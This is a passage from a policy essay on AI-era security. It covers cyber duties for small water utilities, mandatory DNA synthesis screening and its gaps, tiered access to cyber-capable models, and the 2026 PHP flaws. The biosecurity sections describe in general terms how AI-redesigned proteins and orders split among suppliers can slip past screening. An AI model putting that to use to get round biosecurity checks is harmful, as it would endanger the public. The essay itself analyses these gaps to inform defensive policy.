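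A European town of the same size might have fewer duties as an operator. NIS2 usually exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, unless a disruption could seriously affect public safety or health. Britain's 2018 rules cover drinking-water suppliers only if they serve at least 200,000 people. These exemptions save small utilities money, but they leave out many of the utilities with the weakest defences.

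The costs below are invented, but they show how the bill might divide.

| Measure | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Separating the plant from the office network ($60,000, spread over ten years) | $6,000 |
| Securing remote access | $5,000 |
| Paying a firm to monitor the network | $30,000 |
| Practising manual operation, with the AI scheduler off | $7,000 |
| Assessments, plans and reports | $12,000 |
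| **Total** | **$60,000** |

That is $20 per household, or 3% of the utility's revenue. In a city with 150,000 households, the same protection might cost eight times as much in total but only $3.20 per household.

Whether the town should spend the money depends on the risk. Suppose an attack cut off the water for a week and cost each household $100 a day. Residents would lose $2.1 million, while the utility would lose about $38,000 in sales. Without a duty, the utility would therefore spend too little on security, which is the basic argument for imposing one. But the United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Even if 50 of them suffered such an attack every year, the risk for this town would be one in 1,000, and removing it would be worth only $2,100 a year.

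At that level of risk, the law shouldn't require operators to spend the full $60,000. It could still require steps that take a few hours, such as taking controllers off the internet and replacing factory passwords. Practising manual operation is easier to justify because the same skill helps in a storm or when the AI scheduler fails. Monitoring would become worthwhile if 30 towns shared a team at $10,000 each and AI made attacks five times as common. The calculation assumes that attacks hit one town at a time. If an attacker used a shared supplier to reach a hundred towns at once, neighbouring towns couldn't lend crews and water tankers, and each outage would be worse.

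The objection that duties without money produce paperwork holds for some of the town's duties. If the town can raise only $12,000, it will probably spend all of it on assessments, plans and reports, because federal law requires them. Under the 2018 law, the utility certifies to the EPA that it has done an assessment, but it doesn't have to submit the assessment or repair what it finds. The objection is much less convincing for duties that require a physical result, since an inspector can quickly check whether a controller is on the internet or watch the staff run the pumps by hand.

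SC Media's commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* also warns that rigid checklists soon become obsolete and that rules can create a "compliance ceiling", where companies do only the minimum. It favors flexible rules about outcomes. Such rules suit a large power company with its own specialists, but a utility with a part-time contractor needs to know exactly what to do. A short list of basics goes out of date slowly, since measures such as changing factory passwords were already good advice 20 years ago.

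Someone still has to pay for anything beyond the basics. The main public loan fund for drinking water can finance equipment but not running costs, which make up most of the cost here. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys, whom Sabin quotes, says that recent cuts to federal cybersecurity resources and uncertainty about federal grants leave communities more vulnerable to attack. There is a good case for using national taxes, because some attackers appear to work for foreign governments, which towns don't normally pay to defend themselves against. But the money should come with a security duty, because a town with an unrestricted grant and a leaking water main would quite reasonably spend the money on the leak.

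## The case for controls on synthetic DNA and biological design tools

Checks on synthetic DNA could help protect against biological attacks whichever AI model an attacker uses, much as security duties can protect a power plant. A biological design is only text until someone makes it. Most laboratories that need a long stretch of DNA send its sequence, written as a string of letters, to a company that makes the molecule and ships it. The company sees the order before the molecule exists, whether the customer designed the sequence with Evo 2, got it from a chatbot or copied it from a published paper. Ram (2026) therefore calls these suppliers "the last checkpoint".

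The case for controls on synthetic DNA predates today's AI. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without properly vetting the buyer. Many suppliers have since screened orders voluntarily.

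The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Such a law would require little of them, because DNA suppliers would do most of the work. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) mentions that American DNA manufacturers signed too. Their signatures are better evidence that suppliers can bear the burden, though a law would impose the same cost on their rivals.

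Screening by suppliers can't stop every threat. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that people can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch, according to Wang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science. A state laboratory could also make its own DNA. Screening is most useful against people who need a supplier, probably including most of the amateurs Amodei fears.

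### From the order to the report

Screening starts with software that compares each order with a database of known pathogen and toxin sequences. The software checks both the DNA and the protein it would produce, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. If the match is close enough, the software flags the order for human review, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains.

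Sequence similarity is an imperfect guide to danger because a harmless gene may resemble one from a dangerous virus, and a newly designed toxin may resemble nothing in the database. *Beyond sequence similarity* therefore proposes software that predicts what a sequence would do. The number of possible proteins is vast, but physics and chemistry allow relatively few of them to work, and a model could learn those constraints. The proposal starts with toxins, whose effects are easier to predict than those of a whole virus.

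The supplier then checks who the customer is, whether the institution is genuine and whether the stated purpose makes sense. A vaccine laboratory has good reasons to order part of a dangerous virus, but a private individual with no laboratory usually doesn't.

Someone could also split a dangerous sequence into pieces that look harmless separately. A supplier can check whether one customer's orders fit together, but it can't see what the customer bought elsewhere. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raises this objection to the current American rules. To catch such a customer, suppliers, or the companies that screen for them, would have to compare records.

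The last step is to report suspicious orders, since a customer turned away by one supplier can try another. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. At exactly 80%, an attacker who picked one supplier at random would have a 20% chance of finding one that didn't screen. An attacker who could try five would have a 67% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). If the first refusal led to a report and a visit from the police, the chance would stay near 20%.

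This assumes that the attacker can't tell which suppliers screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) lists keeping attackers uncertain about this among Sentinel Bio's goals. This goal conflicts somewhat with openness, because publicly naming every supplier that fails to screen would embarrass those suppliers but also help the attacker.

### Ten dangerous orders in a million

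Even good screening software produces mostly false alarms, because dangerous orders are rare. If suppliers received a million orders a year and 10 were dangerous, software that caught 95% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would flag about 10,000 orders. Only 9 or 10 of those would be dangerous. A reviewer who checked four flagged orders a day would find a dangerous one about once a year.

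The supplier could make the software less sensitive. If wrong flags fell to 0.1% and the catch rate to 80%, reviewers would have only about 1,000 orders to check, but two dangerous orders would get through instead of none or one.

Checking customers works better. Suppose the check clears 99% of the harmless customers whose orders the software flagged, but only 10% of the dangerous ones. About 100 harmless orders and 8 or 9 dangerous ones would remain, few enough for specialists to investigate properly. The weakness is that an attacker with a job at a legitimate laboratory would probably pass. Such a person may also gain more from AI than a beginner does, if the review of the field mentioned earlier is right.

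If a specialist earning $100 an hour spent half an hour reviewing each of the 10,000 flags, the total would be $500,000, or an average of 50 cents per order. That is cheap, but suppliers compete on price. Gronvall told KPBS (2019) that the cost of making genes was falling while screening costs were "kind of fixed", so screening takes up a growing share of the price. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier may win an order as a result of skipping the checks.

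### Proteins that the software did not recognise

In October 2025 Science published a study in which Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his colleagues tested screening software against proteins redesigned by AI. The software could miss redesigned versions of harmful proteins because they no longer looked enough like the originals. Updates to the software made it better at recognising them.

The study did not show that an attacker could use the redesigned proteins. They had the right predicted shape, but a protein can have roughly the right shape and still not work. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools may not be good enough to make proteins that still work and also get past the updated software. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) report this result in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* and also test how well four updated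 screening tools recognise short pieces of redesigned proteins.

Two of the tools reliably recognised the proteins from pieces as short as 50 letters. A third missed too many dangerous pieces and a fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but different versions of both did better. The test counted a protein as caught if a tool flagged at least one of its pieces. That makes sense when one supplier sees the whole order, but it overstates the protection when the order is split among several.

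Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, so they have an interest in good results. Still, they expect the existing tools to become ineffective if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, and no tool that judges proteins by their function is ready for daily use. A 50-letter piece of DNA may not contain enough information to show what the whole protein does. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Drew Endy was not convinced the original fix would be enough. He and his colleagues asked whether it is easier to design a new harmful function with AI or to detect one that nobody has seen before.

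The answer will probably change over time, which is a reason to update screening often but not to delay it. Most people screening is meant to stop would struggle to make even a known virus and would gain little from a redesigned protein that might not work.

### What the American policy requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, a national policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA. It replaces a 2024 framework and, after a phased introduction, takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for research in the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from approved suppliers. An approved supplier has to:

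- put every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters in a sequence, through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The 2024 framework also included a 50-letter limit, which was due to replace its initial 200-letter limit in October 2026. The larger change is that suppliers will no longer vouch for themselves. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

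The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. New machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Gronvall notes that this rule doesn't apply to the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those machines but doesn't require it.

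A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. A university with $300 million a year in federal grants would risk far more than it could save by using a cheaper supplier. Agencies may hesitate to impose such a severe penalty, but the threat should persuade most universities to check where their staff buy DNA.

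NIST may be the weakest part of the plan. Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he warns that the agency has a lot of work to do in a short time and may not get the money to do it. A future president could also revise the policy without congressional approval.

### Buyers without federal money

The policy controls suppliers through customers who depend on federal grants, and a lone person planning an attack is unlikely to be one of them. About a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that serves universities may decide to screen every customer because running two systems is inconvenient, but it is not required to, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A supplier with only private customers has little reason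 to screen.

Two bills would cover these buyers by regulating suppliers directly. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill, S. 3741, which would require the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers. It would apply to every supplier that sells to American customers and subject them to audits and tests that try to get around their screening, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that the bill would also create a testing ground at NIST for new biosecurity tools and order a review of gaps in federal oversight.

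ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, as narrower than the Senate's. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, including their sales to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules, which it would review every two years, and NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative is aiming for the next Congress.

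The main danger of such a law is that it could favour big companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free, open-source screening tools, so a small supplier doesn't have to write its own. But it still has to pay people to review the flags, so the free tools only partly reduce the big companies' advantage.

### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

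Other governments are also moving from voluntary to compulsory screening, though only the United States has tied screening to public funding. The table's descriptions of foreign rules are based on Mehta and Hopkins.

| | Who must screen | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, NSTM-6 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded researchers | Loss of federal funding | Full force in October 2027 |
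| United Kingdom | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | None comparable to the American funding rule | Published in October 2024 |
| European Union, proposed Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits by member states and fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand, Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers, under rules a regulator would write | Left to the regulator | Stalled over genetically modified organisms |

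The EU proposal is the strongest because it applies regardless of who the buyer is or where the money comes from. New Zealand's experience shows the disadvantage of putting a widely supported measure in a controversial bill.

Countries without rules matter more than the differences in the table. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The problem is probably less severe than those figures suggest, because a few large companies that screen may sell more DNA than hundreds of small ones that don't, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

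China has about 34% of the world's suppliers of synthetic DNA, ChinaTalk reports, but no national rules on screening. Some of the largest Chinese companies, including BGI, have joined an industry group whose members promise to screen. Mehta and Hopkins expect American rules to spread through trade, because American buyers account for 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them. This gives suppliers a good reason to install screening, but not necessarily to use it for customers in countries that don't require it. ChinaTalk therefore wants screening on the agenda of US-China talks about AI, since it would place little burden on AI developers in either country.

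### Limits on data and design tools

A second set of proposals would act earlier, on biological design tools and their training data. Developers could leave the most dangerous data out of training, as the researchers who designed the bacteriophages did with viruses that infect humans. They could also let only vetted scientists use the most capable tools. Anthropic already does this to some extent. It has kept protein design and other advanced biology out of general access in its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

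Experts who ranked possible safeguards in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) favoured removing hazardous information from models, filtering what users ask and what the tools produce, and checking a tool's records before anyone makes the DNA. Checking records would help with redesigned proteins, because screening software examines only the finished sequence, while the design tool's record may show that the user started from a toxin. An attacker could use a tool that keeps no records, so a missing record would have to prompt closer checks.

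Many scientists dislike such limits because biology depends on sharing. Researchers publish genomes so that others can check their work, track outbreaks and develop drugs, and they can't always predict who will need the data. Restrictions could also favour famous universities over a small laboratory in a poor country, even if the laboratory has equally good reasons to study a local virus. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that excessive regulation could slow American medical research and AI, while weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse.

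Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biology at RAND, replies that most data can stay open. She wants large new projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists can use the most easily misused datasets. Restricting only a few datasets would affect far fewer harmless projects than a rule for all biological data, which would obstruct thousands.

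If, hypothetically, 2,000 scientists a year each spent ten hours applying for a restricted dataset, they would lose 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's full-time work. The restriction would be worth that time if the data would make it much easier to turn a mild virus into a deadly one, but not if someone could find equivalent data on a public website. Limits are therefore easier to justify for new data than for genomes published decades ago, since nobody can withdraw those.

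Advocates of screening also argue that scientists would lose much more after an attack than they would from screening. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that a deliberate pandemic would almost certainly lead to draconian restrictions on research. The paper describes a free, automated screener that keeps customers' sequences private, which addresses companies' fear of exposing valuable drug designs. But the screener's creators expect advances in protein design to gradually undermine it.

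Controls on design tools and controls on DNA fail in different circumstances. People can keep using copies of an open design tool long after its developer withdraws it, but they still need someone to supply the DNA. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that AI can help moderately skilled people change existing viruses, but that they will still need vital parts of the biological supply chain to make them. Vetting the users of design tools, in turn, could stop someone from designing a protein that DNA screening software wouldn't recognise. With limited money and patience, governments should probably put DNA screening first, because its burden on science is smaller and easier to measure.

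Two bills introduced in September 2026 would instead have the federal government protect genetic data and biotechnology facilities against malicious actors, according to The Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Better security would help enforce restrictions on data, but someone would still have to decide which data to restrict.

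### RAND's nine layers

Even supporters of screening doubt that it can work alone. Monrad and colleagues write that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because of new ways to assemble DNA from short pieces. They are working on screening for shorter pieces, but say they would prioritize screening less if it became less robust than they had hoped.

In August 2026, in *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND (2026) proposed nine measures that would work together:

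- three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open models;
- one extends screening to more of the products needed to make a weapon and to the people who buy them;
- two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments;
- three deter attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker and responding quickly to an outbreak.

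The strategy focuses on extreme events, at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count. Guerra said on RAND's podcast (2026) that several layers of safeguards are needed because an attacker may get around any one of them. If four independent safeguards each stopped half of all attempts, about 6% would get past all four. A state laboratory that trained its own models and made its own DNA would avoid two of them, so 25% of its attempts would get past the other two.

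RAND therefore recommends different defences for different attackers. Restricting access to materials and information may stop an individual with little money or skill. A government is more likely to give up if it expects other countries to trace the attack or contain the outbreak before it achieves anything. This approach is sensible, but neither prospect is likely to deter a small group that wants as many deaths as possible and doesn't expect to survive.

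Sharing warning signs is probably the most valuable addition to screening, because it reduces false alarms. In the example of a million orders, the software flagged about 10,000, of which 9 or 10 were dangerous. Suppose that, because of questions about pathogens, an AI company had closed the accounts of half the dangerous customers but only one in 1,000 of the harmless customers with flagged orders. About 15 flagged orders would then come from people with closed accounts, and 4 or 5 of those would be dangerous.

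Investigators could easily handle 15 cases, but to find them, AI companies and DNA suppliers would have to compare information about their customers, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. A first version of this comparison could cover only customers whose DNA orders a specialist had reviewed and still found suspicious, which would leave out most scientists' names. RAND says no single company, agency or country can build the necessary system, and that several of the nine measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts without other countries.

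## The case for strengthening defenders first

DNA screening and chatbot filters both aim to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. Some researchers expect such controls to fail eventually because the abilities will spread whatever governments do. They would put more public effort into finding software flaws, detecting outbreaks early and recovering quickly.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broad version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that a model often lacks the context needed to identify a harmful request. A persuasive email, for example, could be used for marketing or fraud. An email provider that sees the message going to thousands of strangers is in a better position to stop it. They also object that restricting powerful models to a few companies would leave everyone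 dependent on those companies' security.

Jamie Bernardi and four co-authors are less opposed to controls on models. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), they argue that these controls become less practical as more developers build advanced AI, and that society should also adapt. They propose measures to avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy the damage. To protect a water supply, these could be prosecuting hackers, separating the plant from the office network, and practising manual operation, respectively.

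AI companies apply the argument mostly to computer security, and with more urgency. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) predicts fully autonomous attacks and promises to equip "trusted defenders everywhere" first. The companies' version of the argument therefore depends on restricting the best models, at least temporarily, so that defenders get them before attackers do. Its value depends on how long the restriction lasts. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called this period of restriction an "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay.

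### Who gets the models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to developers less committed to safety. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop.

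In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a programme for other security professionals. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, began in May and has had two tiers since August. The table is based partly on Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Tier | Who can get it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software and confirming flaws |
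| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government | Tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Defensive work with general-purpose models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved users whose work includes advanced research or simulated attacks | Work with specialised cyber models that refuse fewer requests |

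Users have to accept some supervision. Anthropic generally keeps their data to look for misuse, and asks users for proof of their own security controls. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires legal statements. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key.

The tiers differ a lot in practice. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 plan and carry out ten simulated attacks, with five attempts at each. Without special access, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded with Defense Access, and 34 succeeded with Red Team Access. An impostor who got into the lowest tier would therefore get fairly little help with an attack. The test doesn't show whether the remaining blocks also hinder ordinary defensive work.

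OpenAI has put more emphasis on organisations with small budgets. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. Water utilities, grid operators, local governments and community banks are among those eligible. A week before the announcement, more than 100 technology and security companies had published an open letter asking AI developers for this kind of access and help using it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (2026).

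### More flaws than anyone can fix

The programmes have increased the number of flaws that defenders find. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes, and Microsoft expected its batches of fixes to keep growing for some time.

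Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Counting flaws of every severity, they had fixed 97 of 1,596, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

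The security expert Bruce Schneier found these figures suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws. But Schneier's doubt about Mythos is reasonable, because Anthropic's comparison with Opus 4.6 shows only that Mythos beats an older Anthropic model. Still, security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

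Anthropic also said in May that it was too early to expect many fixes, because maintainers customarily get 90 days. That explanation was weaker by October. Partners had found at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and Anthropic had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches. Even if each patch had fixed one serious flaw, more than 70% of the serious flaws would have remained. The real share could be higher or lower, since one patch can fix several flaws and only 33 organisations supplied data.

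Companies fix their own code faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. To help open-source maintainers, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which engineers check AI findings before they reach maintainers, then help to write and test the fixes. A government funding defence would probably do more good by paying for this checking and fixing than for more searches for flaws.

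### Eighty-five days of exposure

The number of security flaws can matter much more than how soon AI lets attackers exploit them, which is what people often worry about. If a flaw comes to light on day 0, attackers have a working exploit on day 5, and a company installs the fix on day 90, the company is exposed for 85 days. For N such flaws, with an exploit on day E and a fix on day F, the total exposure is N × (F − E) flaw-days.

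| | Flaws | Exploit | Fix | Flaw-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | Day 5 | Day 90 | 85 |
| Faster attackers | 1 | Day 1 | Day 90 | 89 |
| Faster attackers and four times as many flaws | 4 | Day 1 | Day 90 | 356 |
| The same, with faster fixes | 4 | Day 1 | Day 30 | 116 |

Speeding up the attackers adds only four days of exposure, because the company was slow to install fixes anyway, whereas quadrupling the number of flaws quadruples it. To get back to 85 flaw-days, the company would have to install all four fixes by about day 22. The attackers' speed matters more to a company that installs fixes quickly, as in the earlier example of the two banks.

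In the same example, if trusted access delayed the attackers' exploits by 60 days, from day 1 to day 61, the total would fall from 356 flaw-days to 116, the same as if the company had installed its fixes 60 days sooner. Doing both would eliminate the exposure. But the delay helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws, not just to find more of them.

Flaw-days measure how many openings attackers have, not the chance of a break-in. An attacker who needs only one of four openings gains less from the other three, and may still get in after defenders close three.

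### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws. Either could let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. Every PHP version of the past decade had at least one of them. Researchers had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought them too complicated to exploit. In August 2026 a security firm called Calif exploited them using AI and human expertise, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarises reports by WIRED and the Guardian. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently.

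The response to critical flaws in PHP supports the argument for strengthening defenders first. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* describes how PHP's maintainers, AI and security companies, and governments cooperated for two months before the public knew about the flaws. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had protections running about nine hours before the announcement, including for non-paying customers.

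However, details leaked and forced the maintainers to bring the release forward, according to The News' *Critical PHP security vulnerabilities* (2026). Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and soon millions. Amazon said attackers were exploiting the flaws broadly, but the PHP Foundation said three days after the release that it had seen no successful attack.

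The longer-term danger is servers that nobody maintains. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the computer forensics expert Hal Pomeranz predicts that many devices with PHP built in "will never be patched". In the exposure example, these devices would have no fix date and would stay exposed indefinitely. AI also made an old weakness that people had considered harmless urgent, so defenders may have to reconsider other flaws they had chosen not to fix.

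Protecting systems interrupted some services. The US National Security Agency recommended taking vulnerable systems offline if their owners couldn't fix them promptly, according to The Indian Express's *PHP security alert* (2026). Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution while staff installed the updates. There is little public evidence so far that the surge in fixes has also caused more accidental outages from faulty fixes, like the one caused by CrowdStrike's update in 2024.

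Installing more software fixes could easily cause more failures. If one fix in 1,000 breaks something important, a company that installs 200 a year has an 18% chance of at least one such failure. If it installs 1,000, the chance is 63%. Companies can reduce this risk by installing each fix on a few machines first, but that takes up some of the time they are trying to save.

### Britain's money for defence

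Three days after the PHP announcement, Britain set out about £600 million of spending on AI, largely for defence against health and security threats. Of that, £130 million is for cyber defence, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, with £60 million going to the National Cyber Shield and £70 million to a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre.

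The Cyber Shield is meant to use AI agents to find and repair weaknesses across the country at machine speed. The £60 million pays for a first phase, including a £25 million fund for British companies, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the vulnerability centre will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. James Mackay of MetaCompliance, a company that sells security training, noted that nobody yet knows how far the Shield's tools will act without human oversight. It would be safer at first for the agents to propose repairs and engineers to approve them, as with AI in a control room.

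The £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab applies the same thinking to disease. Its first two tasks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, a health agency that notices an outbreak 20 days sooner faces a sixteenth as many cases when it starts to respond. The government is spending another £65 million on countermeasures against pathogens.

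Putting defenders first is still a weaker strategy in biology than in computing. Cloudflare could protect its customers within hours, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, no matter how quickly AI designs it. Many people could die in the meantime, which is a strong reason to keep DNA screening even if the lab succeeds.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the UK's AI biosecurity lab up to £200 million in non-cash support, according to Stan (2026) in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, but the lab can't use credits to pay staff such as virologists. Stan also notes that the announcement didn't include a director, site or start date, or the number of years the public money has to last.

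### Who chooses the defenders

Private companies decide who counts as a trusted defender, and for the most sensitive work Anthropic decides together with the US government. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed it to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) counts more than 100 of them. A foreign power company that relied on the model would have had no say in these decisions.

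Supporters can reply that someone has to refuse suspicious applicants, and that a company knows its own model best. Those are reasons to vet applicants, but the seller doesn't have to make the final decision. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be the best place for its work with defenders. Such a body could publish the criteria and hear appeals from organisations that a company had turned down.

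Many countries get little or no direct access. When Glasswing reached India in June, only a few unnamed organisations could use Mythos, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to include more organisations overseas, and OpenAI plans to extend its subsidies to partner countries. But the United States tends to come first. At the end of November, Anthropic offered its newer Mythos 5.2 to verified defenders in the American public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

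The best reply is that a fix to shared software helps everyone who installs it. A school in Kenya can download the PHP update for free, even though no Kenyan helped find the flaw. But countries outside the programmes still need their own access for software written specifically for them, such as the national payment systems that Adrian and colleagues would check first.

The last main objection is that defenders come to depend on the companies whose models increase the danger. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, writes that Britain is trying to act as an "honest broker" in monitoring and regulating AI. The biosecurity lab's reliance on OpenAI and Anthropic makes that harder. But judging their models is mainly the job of the AI Security Institute, which is getting £120 million in public money. Dan Jarvis, then Britain's security minister, said the country would not protect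 its central services "simply by purchasing off-the-shelf vendor solutions", according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*.

Refusing the companies' help would leave defenders with weaker tools, at least for now. Defenders can limit their dependence by keeping their records and test results in a form another company's model can use, and by regularly trying a second model. Anthropic says that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, so a water utility may not need the most advanced one. It will still need someone to check and install the fixes after OpenAI's six months of credits run out, and it should decide who will do this before accepting the credits.

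## The case for voluntary commitments and existing law

Anthropic and OpenAI set up their programmes for defenders without any law requiring them to. Opponents of new AI laws expect companies to take many other precautions for their own reasons, and think police, courts and regulators can use existing powers against anyone who does harm. President Trump, who holds this view, said after meeting technology executives on 29 September 2026 that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

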